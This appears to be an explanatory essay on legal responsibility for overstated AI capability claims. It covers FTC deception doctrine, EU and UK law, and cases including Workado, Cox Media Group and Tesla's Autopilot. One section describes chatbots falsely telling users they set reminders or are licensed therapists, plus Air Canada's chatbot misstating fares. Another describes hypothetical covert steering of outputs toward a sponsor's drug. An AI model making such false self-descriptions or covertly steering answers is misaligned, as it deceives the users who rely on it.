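# Who is responsible when AI capabilities are misrepresented: developers, marketers and the law

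## Capability claims, the firms that make them and the law that governs them

A capability claim is a statement, name, figure or demonstration that conveys to buyers or users what an AI system can do or how reliably it does it. Examples include an accuracy percentage on a web page and a video of a car parking itself. Overclaiming means making a capability claim that is false, misleading or unsupported by evidence. AI washing, one kind of overclaiming, means claiming that a product uses AI when it does not, or that its AI is more capable than it is. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled two AI washing cases in March 2024, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions.

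A company can overclaim about a product that works. Samsung advertised a refrigerator whose camera "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge". The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that the camera could identify only 33 foods, and only when they were clearly visible. Samsung dropped the wording before the NAD issued a formal decision, according to TechSpot's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims*. The camera may have worked exactly as its engineers intended, but the advertisement overstated what it could do.

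The people who write claims about what an AI system can do often didn't test it, and may not work for the same company as those who did. When a claim is wrong, each group can blame the other. These claims fall mostly under the general law on deceptive selling, which is decades older than the products.

### How a claim loses its qualifications

Suppose a company builds a model that turns doctors' speech into written notes. Its engineers test it on 2,000 recordings of a single doctor dictating in a quiet room, and it gets 96% of the words right. On 150 recordings from busy hospital wards, where several people talk at once, it gets 81% right. These results are then passed from one person to another.

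| Where the claim appears | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' test report | 96% of words correct in quiet dictation, 81% on wards | Nothing |
| Internal product sheet | 96% word accuracy in dictation; ward use needs more work | The 81% |
| Published model description | 96% word accuracy on our clinical speech test | The warning about wards |
| Advertisement | 96% accurate clinical notes | The test, and the fact that the unit is words |
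| Reseller's sales pitch | So accurate that your nurses can stop checking | The error rate |

The user is a ward nurse who has heard only the last version of the claim, so she stops checking the notes. A 500-word note has 20 wrong words at 96% accuracy and 95 at the ward rate of 81%.

Each writer shortened the previous document for a reader with less time, and none of them made up a number. The reseller's sentence is the first that is plainly false, but two earlier documents are already misleading. The advertisement suggests to hospitals that 96 in 100 notes have no errors, and the published description omits the result a ward manager would most want to see.

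Workado, a US company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The agency alleged that the model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance. When the FTC made the order final in August 2025, it noted that Workado had also advertised that the tool was developed using blog posts and Wikipedia entries. That claim would have reassured a buyer who asked what kinds of text the 98% figure covered.

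### Two departments, or several firms

A developer builds or trains a system or supplies it to others, and a marketer describes and sells it. In the simplest case, one company employs both, as engineers and as marketing or sales staff. Regulators treat that company as a single party, responsible for its advertisement no matter which department made the error. The division still matters inside the company, because someone must check the copy against the test report and someone must have the power to stop its publication.

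Elsewhere the line runs between companies. The transcription tool could easily involve four of them:

- a model developer, which trains the speech model and rents out access to it
- a product builder, which adds medical vocabulary, templates and a screen, and so turns the model into something a doctor can use
- a reseller, which sells the product to hospitals, sometimes under its own name (a white-label sale)
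- the hospital, which deploys the product and may make claims of its own, for instance to patients.

One firm can hold several of these roles, and a firm in the middle of the chain holds two. The product builder, for example, receives capability claims from the model developer and makes new ones to the reseller. The firms that know most about the system also tend to be at the opposite end of the chain from those that sell it. The model developer has the ward recordings but may never hear the sales pitch, while the reseller's salesman, who talks to the hospital, may have only a brochure to go on.

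US authorities have pursued more than one firm over the same product. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The same approach is used outside AI. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports a settlement that month with both a martial arts franchisor and the separate organisation that sold its franchises, for a total of $1.85 million. A firm that never speaks to the buyer can also be liable, under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, for supplying others with the means to deceive.

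### The deception test in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices but does not define "deceptive". The agency defined the term in an October 1983 letter to the chairman of a congressional committee, over the dissent of two commissioners. Under the definition, which the FTC (1983) drew from decided cases, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material. The FTC (2025) repeats that definition in the current memorandum on its powers.

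A representation can be express or implied. "96% accurate" is an express claim, and its words fix its meaning. The claim that the figure holds on a hospital ward is at most implied. To find an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear next to each other, and at the nature of the claim and of the transaction. If that does not settle the matter, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey or expert opinion. Omissions can also be deceptive, but a seller must disclose only what is necessary to keep the rest of the message from misleading, not everything a buyer would like to know. Offering a product for sale also implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a firm that sold the tool for use on wards, knowing only the quiet-room result, could face a deception claim even if it printed no figure. An objective claim also implies that the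 advertiser has grounds for it, so making one without evidence is deceptive too. The requirement to have that evidence is known as substantiation.

The FTC then asks how a reasonable member of the audience would take the message. The 1983 letter contrasts drug advertisements addressed to doctors, which the agency reads with a doctor's knowledge in mind, with cures marketed to the terminally ill, who may be especially open to exaggeration. A hospital's head of technology would probably ask which recordings produced the 96%, but a physiotherapist buying the same tool as a phone app probably would not. An interpretation that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, even if it is not the most common one. But a seller of "Danish pastry" is not responsible for the mistake of the few people who think all of it comes from Denmark. The agency judges the net impression of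 the whole advertisement and generally does not pursue puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that nobody relies on it.

The FTC warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many readers only glance at the headline. It also warned that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. This is awkward for AI products because developers often put limitations in technical documentation, and linking an advertisement to a careful model description would not necessarily make the advertisement lawful.

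Finally, the claim must be material, which means likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. The FTC presumes that every express claim is material, and so is information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, efficacy or cost, though the advertiser may rebut this with evidence. Otherwise the agency may need proof, for example that products with the advertised feature cost more than similar products without it. A stated accuracy rate is an express claim about efficacy, so materiality should seldom decide a case over one.

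None of these elements concerns the seller's state of mind. A federal appeals court held in *FTC v. Verity International* (2006) that the FTC does not have to prove an intent to deceive. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) point out in *Comments of Free Press* that it also doesn't have to show that a claim fooled any particular consumer. A marketing department that copies the 96% in good faith can therefore put its company in breach, as can one that hid the ward result.

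Knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks compensation for consumers. To win it after an administrative order, the agency must show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Evidence of the seller's intent can also make the basic case easier to prove, because the agency presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it.

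How far the test applies to AI is disputed. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Deception requires a representation that the outputs contradict, and the agency finds one in the industry's own advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's law firm note *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the premise that AI companies have for years marketed their products, explicitly and implicitly, as giving the best answer they can. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that much of this language is puffery under the 1983 letter, and that the agency presumes consumer expectations and materiality without evidence. Jindia and colleagues, of the advocacy group Free Press, attack the proposal as censorship but write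 that the FTC "can and should" act against deceptive claims about verifiable product performance. The dispute is over what general claims of helpfulness imply, and the agency has a much stronger basis for acting on a specific accuracy figure.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices on a similar test. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, compares American law's reasonable consumer with the directive's average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Instead of materiality, the directive's test is whether the practice is likely to lead that consumer to a decision about a transaction that he or she would not otherwise have made. As in the United States, good faith is not a defence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had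 advertised exclusive rooms after hotels promised exclusivity by contract, but the hotels broke the contract. The EU's Court of Justice held that the advertisement could be misleading however careful the agency had been. A reseller that repeats a developer's accuracy figure is in much the same position. The United Kingdom keeps an average-consumer test in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Both regimes protect people buying for themselves, so a hospital would have to rely on other law, such as contract.

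### Who can act, and what a settlement establishes

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but states and consumers can act on the same facts under state law. Every US state has a similar statute of its own, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025). State attorneys general can typically seek injunctions and civil penalties, and consumers in every state have at least some right to sue. However, twenty-one states exempt insurance companies, and Mississippi attaches so many conditions to its private right to sue that little of it is left. Federal and state authorities also bring cases together. In October 2026, the FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada filed a joint complaint against a contact lens retailer, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*.

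The SEC can act when investors are misled, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can act when the product is financial. Competitors, but not consumers, can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. Competitors can also complain to the NAD, which can only make recommendations, though companies do act on them. TechSpot reported that Microsoft disputed some of the NAD's conclusions about AI advertising but said it would comply anyway. Private claimants can also sue for fraud or breach of contract. They often have to prove reliance, meaning that they acted on the claim, and a resulting loss. The FTC can find deception without proof of either.

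Dickinson argues that sellers' concern for their reputations and the threat of private lawsuits provide most of the deterrence against deception, and that public enforcement is most useful where buyers lack information or lawsuits cost too much. AI accuracy seems to be such a case, since a hospital could discover the 81% figure only by assembling its own recordings and checking the transcripts word by word. In 1983 the commissioners similarly said they would hesitate to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that buyers can easily judge for themselves. Few AI systems sold to organisations are products of that kind.

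The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law to issue a complaint. A company that does not want to fight the agency can settle by consent order, giving up its right to judicial review. The public then usually has thirty days to comment before the agency decides whether to make the order final. Once final, the order binds the company, and the FTC put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation when it announced its settlement with Workado in 2025. That order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and with some exceptions it lasts twenty years.

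A consent order does not establish that the allegations are true. In the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado "neither admits nor denies" them, apart from the facts that give the agency jurisdiction, so the 53% figure is still an allegation that no judge has tested. The order also has little direct force against anyone else. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency ruled deceptive in a case against someone else, but only if that case was litigated rather than settled. A rival selling a text detector with the same unsupported 98% claim could still be sued under Section 5, but Workado's settlement would not make it liable for a civil penalty.

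## Whether overclaiming is a separate problem from a flawed model

The reseller in the transcription example told a hospital that its nurses could stop checking their notes, although the tool got only 81% of words right on wards. The low accuracy is a model flaw, meaning a shortcoming in what the system does, whatever anyone has said about it. The sales pitch is overclaiming. A good enough model would have made the pitch true, so one could treat overclaiming as a symptom of the flaw, which the engineers are responsible for fixing. But if overclaiming is a separate problem, sellers can still claim more than an improved model delivers, and the people who write the pitch are responsible for what it claims.

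### The argument for separateness

Two problems are separate, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if each can occur without the other and if fixing one can leave the other in place. The argument that overclaiming and model flaws are separate in this sense has four premises:

1. A company can sell the same model truthfully or falsely.
2. Changing the words can end a misrepresentation while the model stays as it is.
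3. Overclaiming does harm that the flaw alone would not have done.
4. An overclaim and a flaw call for different evidence and different remedies.

Good and poor systems can each come with true or false claims:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Good system** | A dictation tool that gets 96% of words right in a quiet room, advertised with both the figure and the condition | A refrigerator camera that reliably identifies 33 foods, advertised as recognising whatever is in the fridge |
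| **Poor system** | A ward transcription tool sold as a rough draft with about one word in five wrong | Workado's text detector as the FTC described it, with 98% accuracy advertised and about 53% alleged on non-academic text |

Overclaiming is not only a symptom of poor models, since there are cases in the top right and bottom left cells. A claim can even be false when there is no working system to assess, and adjusting a model would not fix it. The FTC alleged that Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" service did not listen to conversations or use voice data. According to the agency, the service resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

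Italy's competition authority has closed three investigations into AI companies, mostly by getting them to change what they tell users. The cases concerned hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that generative AI systems produce. Mondaq's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice, with no Italian translation, that its replies were "for reference only". According to GRC Report's *Italy Presses AI Firms to Put "Hallucination" Risks Front & Center*, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and the operator of the NOVA AI chatbot platform agreed to tell users, before they register or pay, that outputs may be unreliable and should be verified. NOVA AI must also make clear that it is only an interface to other companies' chatbots. DeepSeek also undertook to invest in reducing hallucinations, but the warnings apply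 whether or not that investment succeeds.

A flawed model causes harm through wrong outputs, which people can often catch. If a 500-word ward note has 95 wrong words and a nurse catches nine in ten of them, about 10 stay in the record. If the reseller has persuaded her not to check, all 95 stay. The model is the same in both cases, so the false claim accounts for about 85 of the errors left in the record. In the quiet-room case, where a note starts with 20 wrong words, the same claim would add only 18. Misplaced trust therefore does more damage when the model is worse. This gives companies good reason to look at performance and advertising together, though they can reduce the damage by working on either.

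Overclaiming can do harm even if nobody acts on a wrong output. A hospital that buys a transcription tool for its wards and gives up on it after a week has wasted its money, even if no error reached a patient's record. Overclaiming also hurts honest competitors, through a mechanism George Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using used cars as the main example. Suppose an accurate transcription tool is worth $1,000 to a hospital and costs $800 to supply, while a poor one is worth $400 and costs $300. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay only the average value, which is $700 if half the tools on sale are accurate. Suppliers of accurate tools can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Hospitals then expect poor tools and pay $400. With these numbers, suppliers of accurate tools stay only if at least two thirds of the tools on sale are accurate.

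If hospitals could trust accuracy figures, they could tell good tools from poor ones, and the supplier of an accurate tool could charge more for it. Overclaiming makes the figures uninformative, because the supplier of a poor tool can also claim 96%. It can therefore drive legitimate business out of the market, which a poor tool with an honest label does not do. Akerlof counted this lost business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to the cheated buyer's loss.

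The evidence differs as well. Someone has to run the system on suitable recordings to show a flaw, but an agency trying to show deception starts from the advertisement and may not need to test the system, because a figure advertised without evidence is an overclaim even if it later turns out to be right. The remedy for a flaw is new training data, a redesign or a withdrawal, while the Workado order restricts what the company may say about its detectors without requiring changes to them. Tesla similarly resolved a regulator's complaint about the name Autopilot by changing the name.

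US enforcement policy now depends on this distinction, which lets an administration that wants to leave model design alone still police advertising. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its investigations and orders for anything that would "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta describes the result as a dual approach, in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about those capabilities.

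### Cases that strain the distinction

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst, 2022) argues that many deployed AI systems fail at their basic task, while debates about AI ethics and policy tend to assume that systems work and then ask whether their use is fair. The paper sorts the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication, which include falsified and overstated capabilities. It thus treats overclaiming as one way for a system to fail, alongside bad design. This grouping makes sense for the people affected, because a tool that cannot do what its vendor promised does not work for them, whether the fault lies in the design or the claim.

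A warning label would not rescue a product that supposedly detects criminality from a photograph of a face, because an honest label would have to disclaim the only function anyone would buy it for. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so the misrepresentation ends only when the company withdraws the product or sells it as something else. Building a useless system is still distinct from selling it, but this distinction does not help the developer much, because a developer who supplies such a product for sale cannot plausibly blame the marketing department for the claim that it works.

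The functionality critique also exposes a weakness in the premise about changing the words. A firm could publish a notice that outputs may be wrong, at almost no cost, instead of repairing a system people rely on. The notice may end the deception while the errors continue. Separating the two problems must not allow a company to substitute a notice for a repair.

In other cases a system works for one purpose but fails at the advertised one. Workado's detector may have classified academic prose reasonably well, but its narrow training became a defect when it was sold for use on marketing copy. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a note from the law firm ZwillGen, gives the example of facial recognition. Developers trained early systems mostly on white male faces, so the systems were accurate for white men but less accurate for women and people with darker skin. Whether such a system belongs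 in the good or the poor row of the table seems to depend on which customers its seller had in mind. Under product liability law, advertising similarly helps determine whether a product is defective.

A system should be judged against the work people actually use it for. Otherwise, a company could move it from one row to the other by rewriting the brochure, and the two problems would not seem separate. A tool that gets 81% of words right on wards is poor at ward transcription whether or not the brochure mentions wards. The advertisement still matters because it may be the reason the hospital put the tool there.

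General-purpose models make it harder to give that answer, because they have no fixed task. In their comment *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF say that accuracy is easy to define for a system that classifies medical images with known diagnoses, but less clear for one that evaluates job applications. They call the concept "incoherent" when applied to the behaviour as a whole of a large language model, which generates text from statistical patterns in its training data, and compare the question with asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. Individual statements can still be right or wrong, and a company can test them in bulk on a defined set of questions. A buyer can therefore check much more if the company names a task and reports the model's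 result on it than if it only claims that the model "is accurate", which gives the buyer little to check.

A claim can also become false after the company publishes it. Many AI products run on a model that another firm hosts and can replace overnight. Suppose the transcription firm measures 96% accuracy in March, and in September the model developer releases an update that handles regional accents better but gets only 91% of words right in ordinary quiet dictation. The brochure is now false, although marketing hasn't changed it. The new version may be better for most users, so the update is hardly a flaw. Yet the developer's engineers created the misrepresentation, and a seller who keeps printing 96% may be in breach without knowing it. An accuracy figure describes one version of a model, so somebody has to repeat the test when the version changes.

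### When the chatbot makes the claim

A chatbot's replies can contain false claims about its own capabilities. It may tell a user that it has set a reminder when it has no such function, or that it is a licensed therapist. Such a reply is a model flaw because the output is wrong, and also a capability claim because it describes what the system is or can do. The company cannot correct the claim without changing the system, either by retraining it or by adding an instruction or a filter.

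Chatbots also misdescribe the companies that run them. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the journal article *New sources of inaccuracy* notes the legal consequences among other effects of hallucinations. The error concerned the airline's fares, not the chatbot's abilities, but here too no marketing department approved the claim before it reached the customer.

California already barred people from using titles that falsely imply a licence to practise a health profession. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The professional licensing boards enforce the law. Because it covers functionality as well as advertising, they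 don't have to decide whether a false credential is a marketing statement or a faulty output. Developers and deployers are both covered, so neither can escape responsibility simply by blaming the other. The law does not cover a chatbot that overstates its accuracy or poses as a lawyer.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In its proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC had to decide which inaccuracies amount to deception. According to DiResta, wrong outputs alone do not necessarily raise an issue under Section 5. But a company may deceive consumers if it misstates how likely wrong outputs are, or if those outputs result from a design decision to put other objectives ahead of the ones users reasonably expect.

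The transcription tool illustrates each situation. If it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it has made an error, but the error alone deceives nobody. If the seller falsely tells wards that the tool is 96% accurate, it has misstated how likely errors are. If the developer secretly trains the tool to replace the drug a doctor names with a sponsor's, it has steered the output. The tool then works as its designers intended, but this deceives customers even if no advertisement contains a false figure, because the industry implicitly promises the best output it can produce. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other objectives, but DiResta notes that the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous enough to change what consumers expect.

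The proposal originated in a December 2025 order from President Trump, which told the FTC to explain when its deception powers override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC says its commissioners approved the draft by 2 votes to 0. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, points out that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a conventional case about misleading claims that a conversational AI tool could replace human customer service staff. The draft therefore cites no enforcement precedent for extending those powers from false performance claims to hidden steering.

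On August 19, 2026, DiResta still described the statement as proposed. A final version would guide the FTC's enforcement but would not have the force of law.

Most of the technical criticism is that the FTC has no benchmark for measuring steering. ZwillGen asked three leading chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King appeared on every list, but the remaining name was Albert Einstein on one list and Henry Ford on the other two. None of these answers is wrong, so none can be the "best" one from which the others deviate. There is also no untouched model that gives neutral answers until a developer interferes. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF explain that a model with only its initial training is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and that the later training that makes it usable involves human judgments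 about which answers are preferable.

ZwillGen also questions the line between a hallucination and a design decision. Developers choose how readily a model guesses instead of declining to answer. A model that guesses more often answers more questions but gets more of them wrong, so its error rate is partly the developer's choice. This is a strong objection to treating every hallucination as merely a limit of the technology. It is a weaker objection to the rule on misstated likelihood, since a company can report an error rate honestly whatever caused it.

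The FTC partly anticipates the complaint about benchmarks in its draft. In passages Sayyed quotes, it accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that this will often match what consumers expect. Sayyed replies that the agency must then identify which undisclosed objectives defeat those expectations, and that it admits in a footnote that the distinction may be hard to make. He proposes limiting the theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. The narrower theory would cover the sponsor's drug but not the list of influential Americans.

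Civil liberties groups object that the FTC would be judging speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, where an agency could decide that a paper that promised the truth had put ideology first and make it carry a prominent disclaimer. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 because the agency's chairman thought doing so would require evaluating the news itself. Sayyed adds that the draft's examples all point in one political direction, with "equity" among the suspect objectives, while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity. Users who meet an undisclosed safety refusal also get something other than what they asked for.

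In *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal "in its entirety", and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) made the same request with eight other organisations. Much of the criticism concerns state law. The FTC had singled out Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force companies to distort outputs, although Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed them. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) rejects the idea that obeying a state AI law could deceive anyone and argues that breaking one is more likely to be deceptive. Sayyed reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that liability attaches to the mismatch between what a company represents and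 what its system does. A company could therefore follow the state law, say that it does so, and comply with both that law and the ban on deception.

FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) supports the proposal, arguing that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection matter as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical questions. Trade associations mostly back the FTC's authority over deception but want a narrower text. CTA (2026), which represents consumer technology companies, asks for a safe harbour for design choices made in good faith to prevent harm. In its example, a user asks whether bleach can be mixed with ammonia, and a bare "yes" is factually correct but omits the warning about toxic gas that a reasonable person would want. NetChoice (2026), an association of internet companies, argues that if the FTC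 excuses accidental errors, it can't sensibly treat deliberate safety measures with more suspicion.

Ordinary performance claims are far less disputed. ACT's *Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), written for small software developers, accepts that misrepresenting the likelihood or severity of hallucinations may be actionable, but insists that an error alone should not establish deception. ZwillGen thinks the existing duty to hold evidence for a claim is enough. Even the three advocacy groups that call the draft unconstitutional accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims. Critics with very different interests therefore distinguish a faulty output from a false statement about how often faults occur. They disagree with the FTC where it uses a broad implied promise to extend its authority to design decisions.

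The commenters also disagree about who should answer for an undisclosed design decision. The draft refers to "AI companies", which could mean the laboratory that trained a model or the start-up that built a customer service assistant on it. NetChoice, whose members include the model developer xAI, wants whoever offers the product to the public to make the disclosure, because the laboratory may never learn that the application exists. Under its proposal, the laboratory would only have to give business customers technical documentation. ACT wants to hold liable the firm that made or controlled the representation and knew enough to correct it. It asks the FTC to say that a downstream firm that describes its own product accurately is not liable for hidden characteristics of a model it neither controls nor makes claims about.

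Each rule is reasonable from the position of the firms that asked for it, but together they could leave a gap. Suppose the model developer steers its model without documenting it, and the start-up describes its assistant accurately as far as it knows. The start-up would be safe under ACT's rule. Under NetChoice's rule, the developer would owe the public no disclosure, and the FTC would judge what the developer told the start-up by the standard of a sophisticated business customer. The consumer who received the steered answers might then have no one to hold responsible.

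## When a name, a demonstration or a boast counts as a claim

A regulator or buyer who accuses a firm of deception usually has to show first that the firm made a claim, and firms often deny that they did. An express claim such as "99% accurate" is hard to deny, but AI companies also sell through names, videos and slogans, which mostly make implied claims. Regulators judge the net impression of the whole advertisement, so one made up entirely of true sentences can still deceive. Suppose the seller of the transcription tool prints "96% of words correct in our dictation test" under a photograph of a doctor talking into a phone on a crowded ward. The sentence is accurate, but the photograph implies that the tool does as well on a crowded ward, where it gets 81% of words correct.

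### Boasts

US courts have distinguished puffery from factual claims largely in lawsuits between competitors. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court described two kinds of puffery: blustering exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and a claim of general superiority so vague that it can only be an opinion. The court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not proved that the slogan affected what people bought. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), another appeals court held that "50% less mowing", said of a variety of grass, was a claim of fact because it was specific and measurable.

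Neither case involved software, but the tests transfer easily. The placings below are predictions, since courts have ruled on few of these phrases.

| Phrase | Likely placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The most advanced AI" | Puffery | "Advanced" has no agreed measure. Next to a chart of test scores, the phrase becomes a claim to lead on those tests. |
| "PhD-level" | Depends on the setting | It is vague as general praise, but specific when a company sells answers in one professional field. |
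| "Hallucination-free" | Fact | A single invented output disproves it. |
| "99% accurate" | Fact | It is a measurement, and it implies that someone ran a suitable test. |
| "So accurate that your nurses can stop checking" | Fact | It has no number, but it tells a hospital that errors are rare enough to ignore. |

"PhD-level" is the hardest to classify. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate. The phrase has a meaning that can be checked, because developers test their models on science questions written by people with doctorates, but a company could say it is only a colourful way of calling a product clever. A court might well call it puffery in an advertisement for a general chatbot, but a pharmacist who sees "PhD-level answers on drug interactions" has much better reason to expect a specialist's reliability.

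"Hallucination-free" is a factual claim, but a seller can dispute what it means. LexisNexis, a legal research company, has advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, this means only that each link leads to a real document. A lawyer might take it to mean that the document also supports the answer. That is a stronger claim, because software can cite a real case and misstate what the court decided.

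Oddly, under the rule about exaggeration, a company may be safer with a wild boast than with a modest one. That makes sense for a café sign advertising the "world's best cup" of coffee, which everyone knows is a joke. But buyers who have watched AI systems improve every few months can't easily tell which boasts about them are impossible, so courts should be slow to assume that nobody believes those boasts. Tesla nonetheless used a version of the exaggeration argument to defend a product name.

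### Names, and California's case against Tesla

In July 2022 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the state's carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of advertising its cars as able to drive themselves. The cars had driver-assistance software, which can steer and brake but needs a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) challenged two names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and two passages of marketing copy. In one passage, Tesla described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the other, it told owners that they would only have to get in and say where to go, and that the car would find a parking space by itself after they got out. The department alleged that Tesla used the names both to identify its products and to claim that the cars would operate autonomously, which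 no Tesla with these features could do.

Tesla failed to get the case dismissed in June 2024, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November.

The judge treated the two names differently. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, from a trade site openly critical of Tesla, quotes the decision as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean that the car fully drives itself. This is a puffery argument, but it fits the name poorly because "Full Self-Driving" describes a specific function, Tesla charged extra for it, and the company's own copy described trips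 on which the driver did nothing. Tesla also argued that this copy only described its plans for the future. The judge rejected that too, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

"Autopilot" was the harder question. Tesla has long said that the word refers to aircraft systems, which do most of the flying but still need a pilot. The judge accepted that the name was not unambiguously false, but placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. A reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention. The FTC similarly says in its 1983 letter on deception that if reasonable consumers can take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company that chooses an ambiguous name therefore risks liability for a false meaning it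 did not intend.

In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing the term "autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. The judge had declined to order compensation for buyers because, according to Electrek, the case had not established a quantifiable loss.

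Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), a statement of February 17, confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It had also dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January and replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

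Four days before the DMV's statement, Tesla had sued to overturn the decision. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that the company asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order. Tesla also wants the right to use both names again, according to Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the findings stand for now. Because a judge made them after hearing evidence from both sides, they carry more weight than the allegations in a consent order, but a court could still set them aside.

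Tesla makes four main arguments:

- The DMV never proved that the names actually confused consumers.
- Nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the car was not autonomous.
- The department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016.
- The order is unconstitutional, as VCPost's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026) reports.

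The argument about confusion looks weak on the facts. The judge considered surveys of how people understood the marketing, and Electrek reports that Tesla's own poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Under the FTC's test, a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The court will have to decide whether California's vehicle law requires more. The department knew about the name for years and stayed silent, which may be a reason to spare Tesla a heavy penalty, but that did not help a driver who misunderstood the name in 2021.

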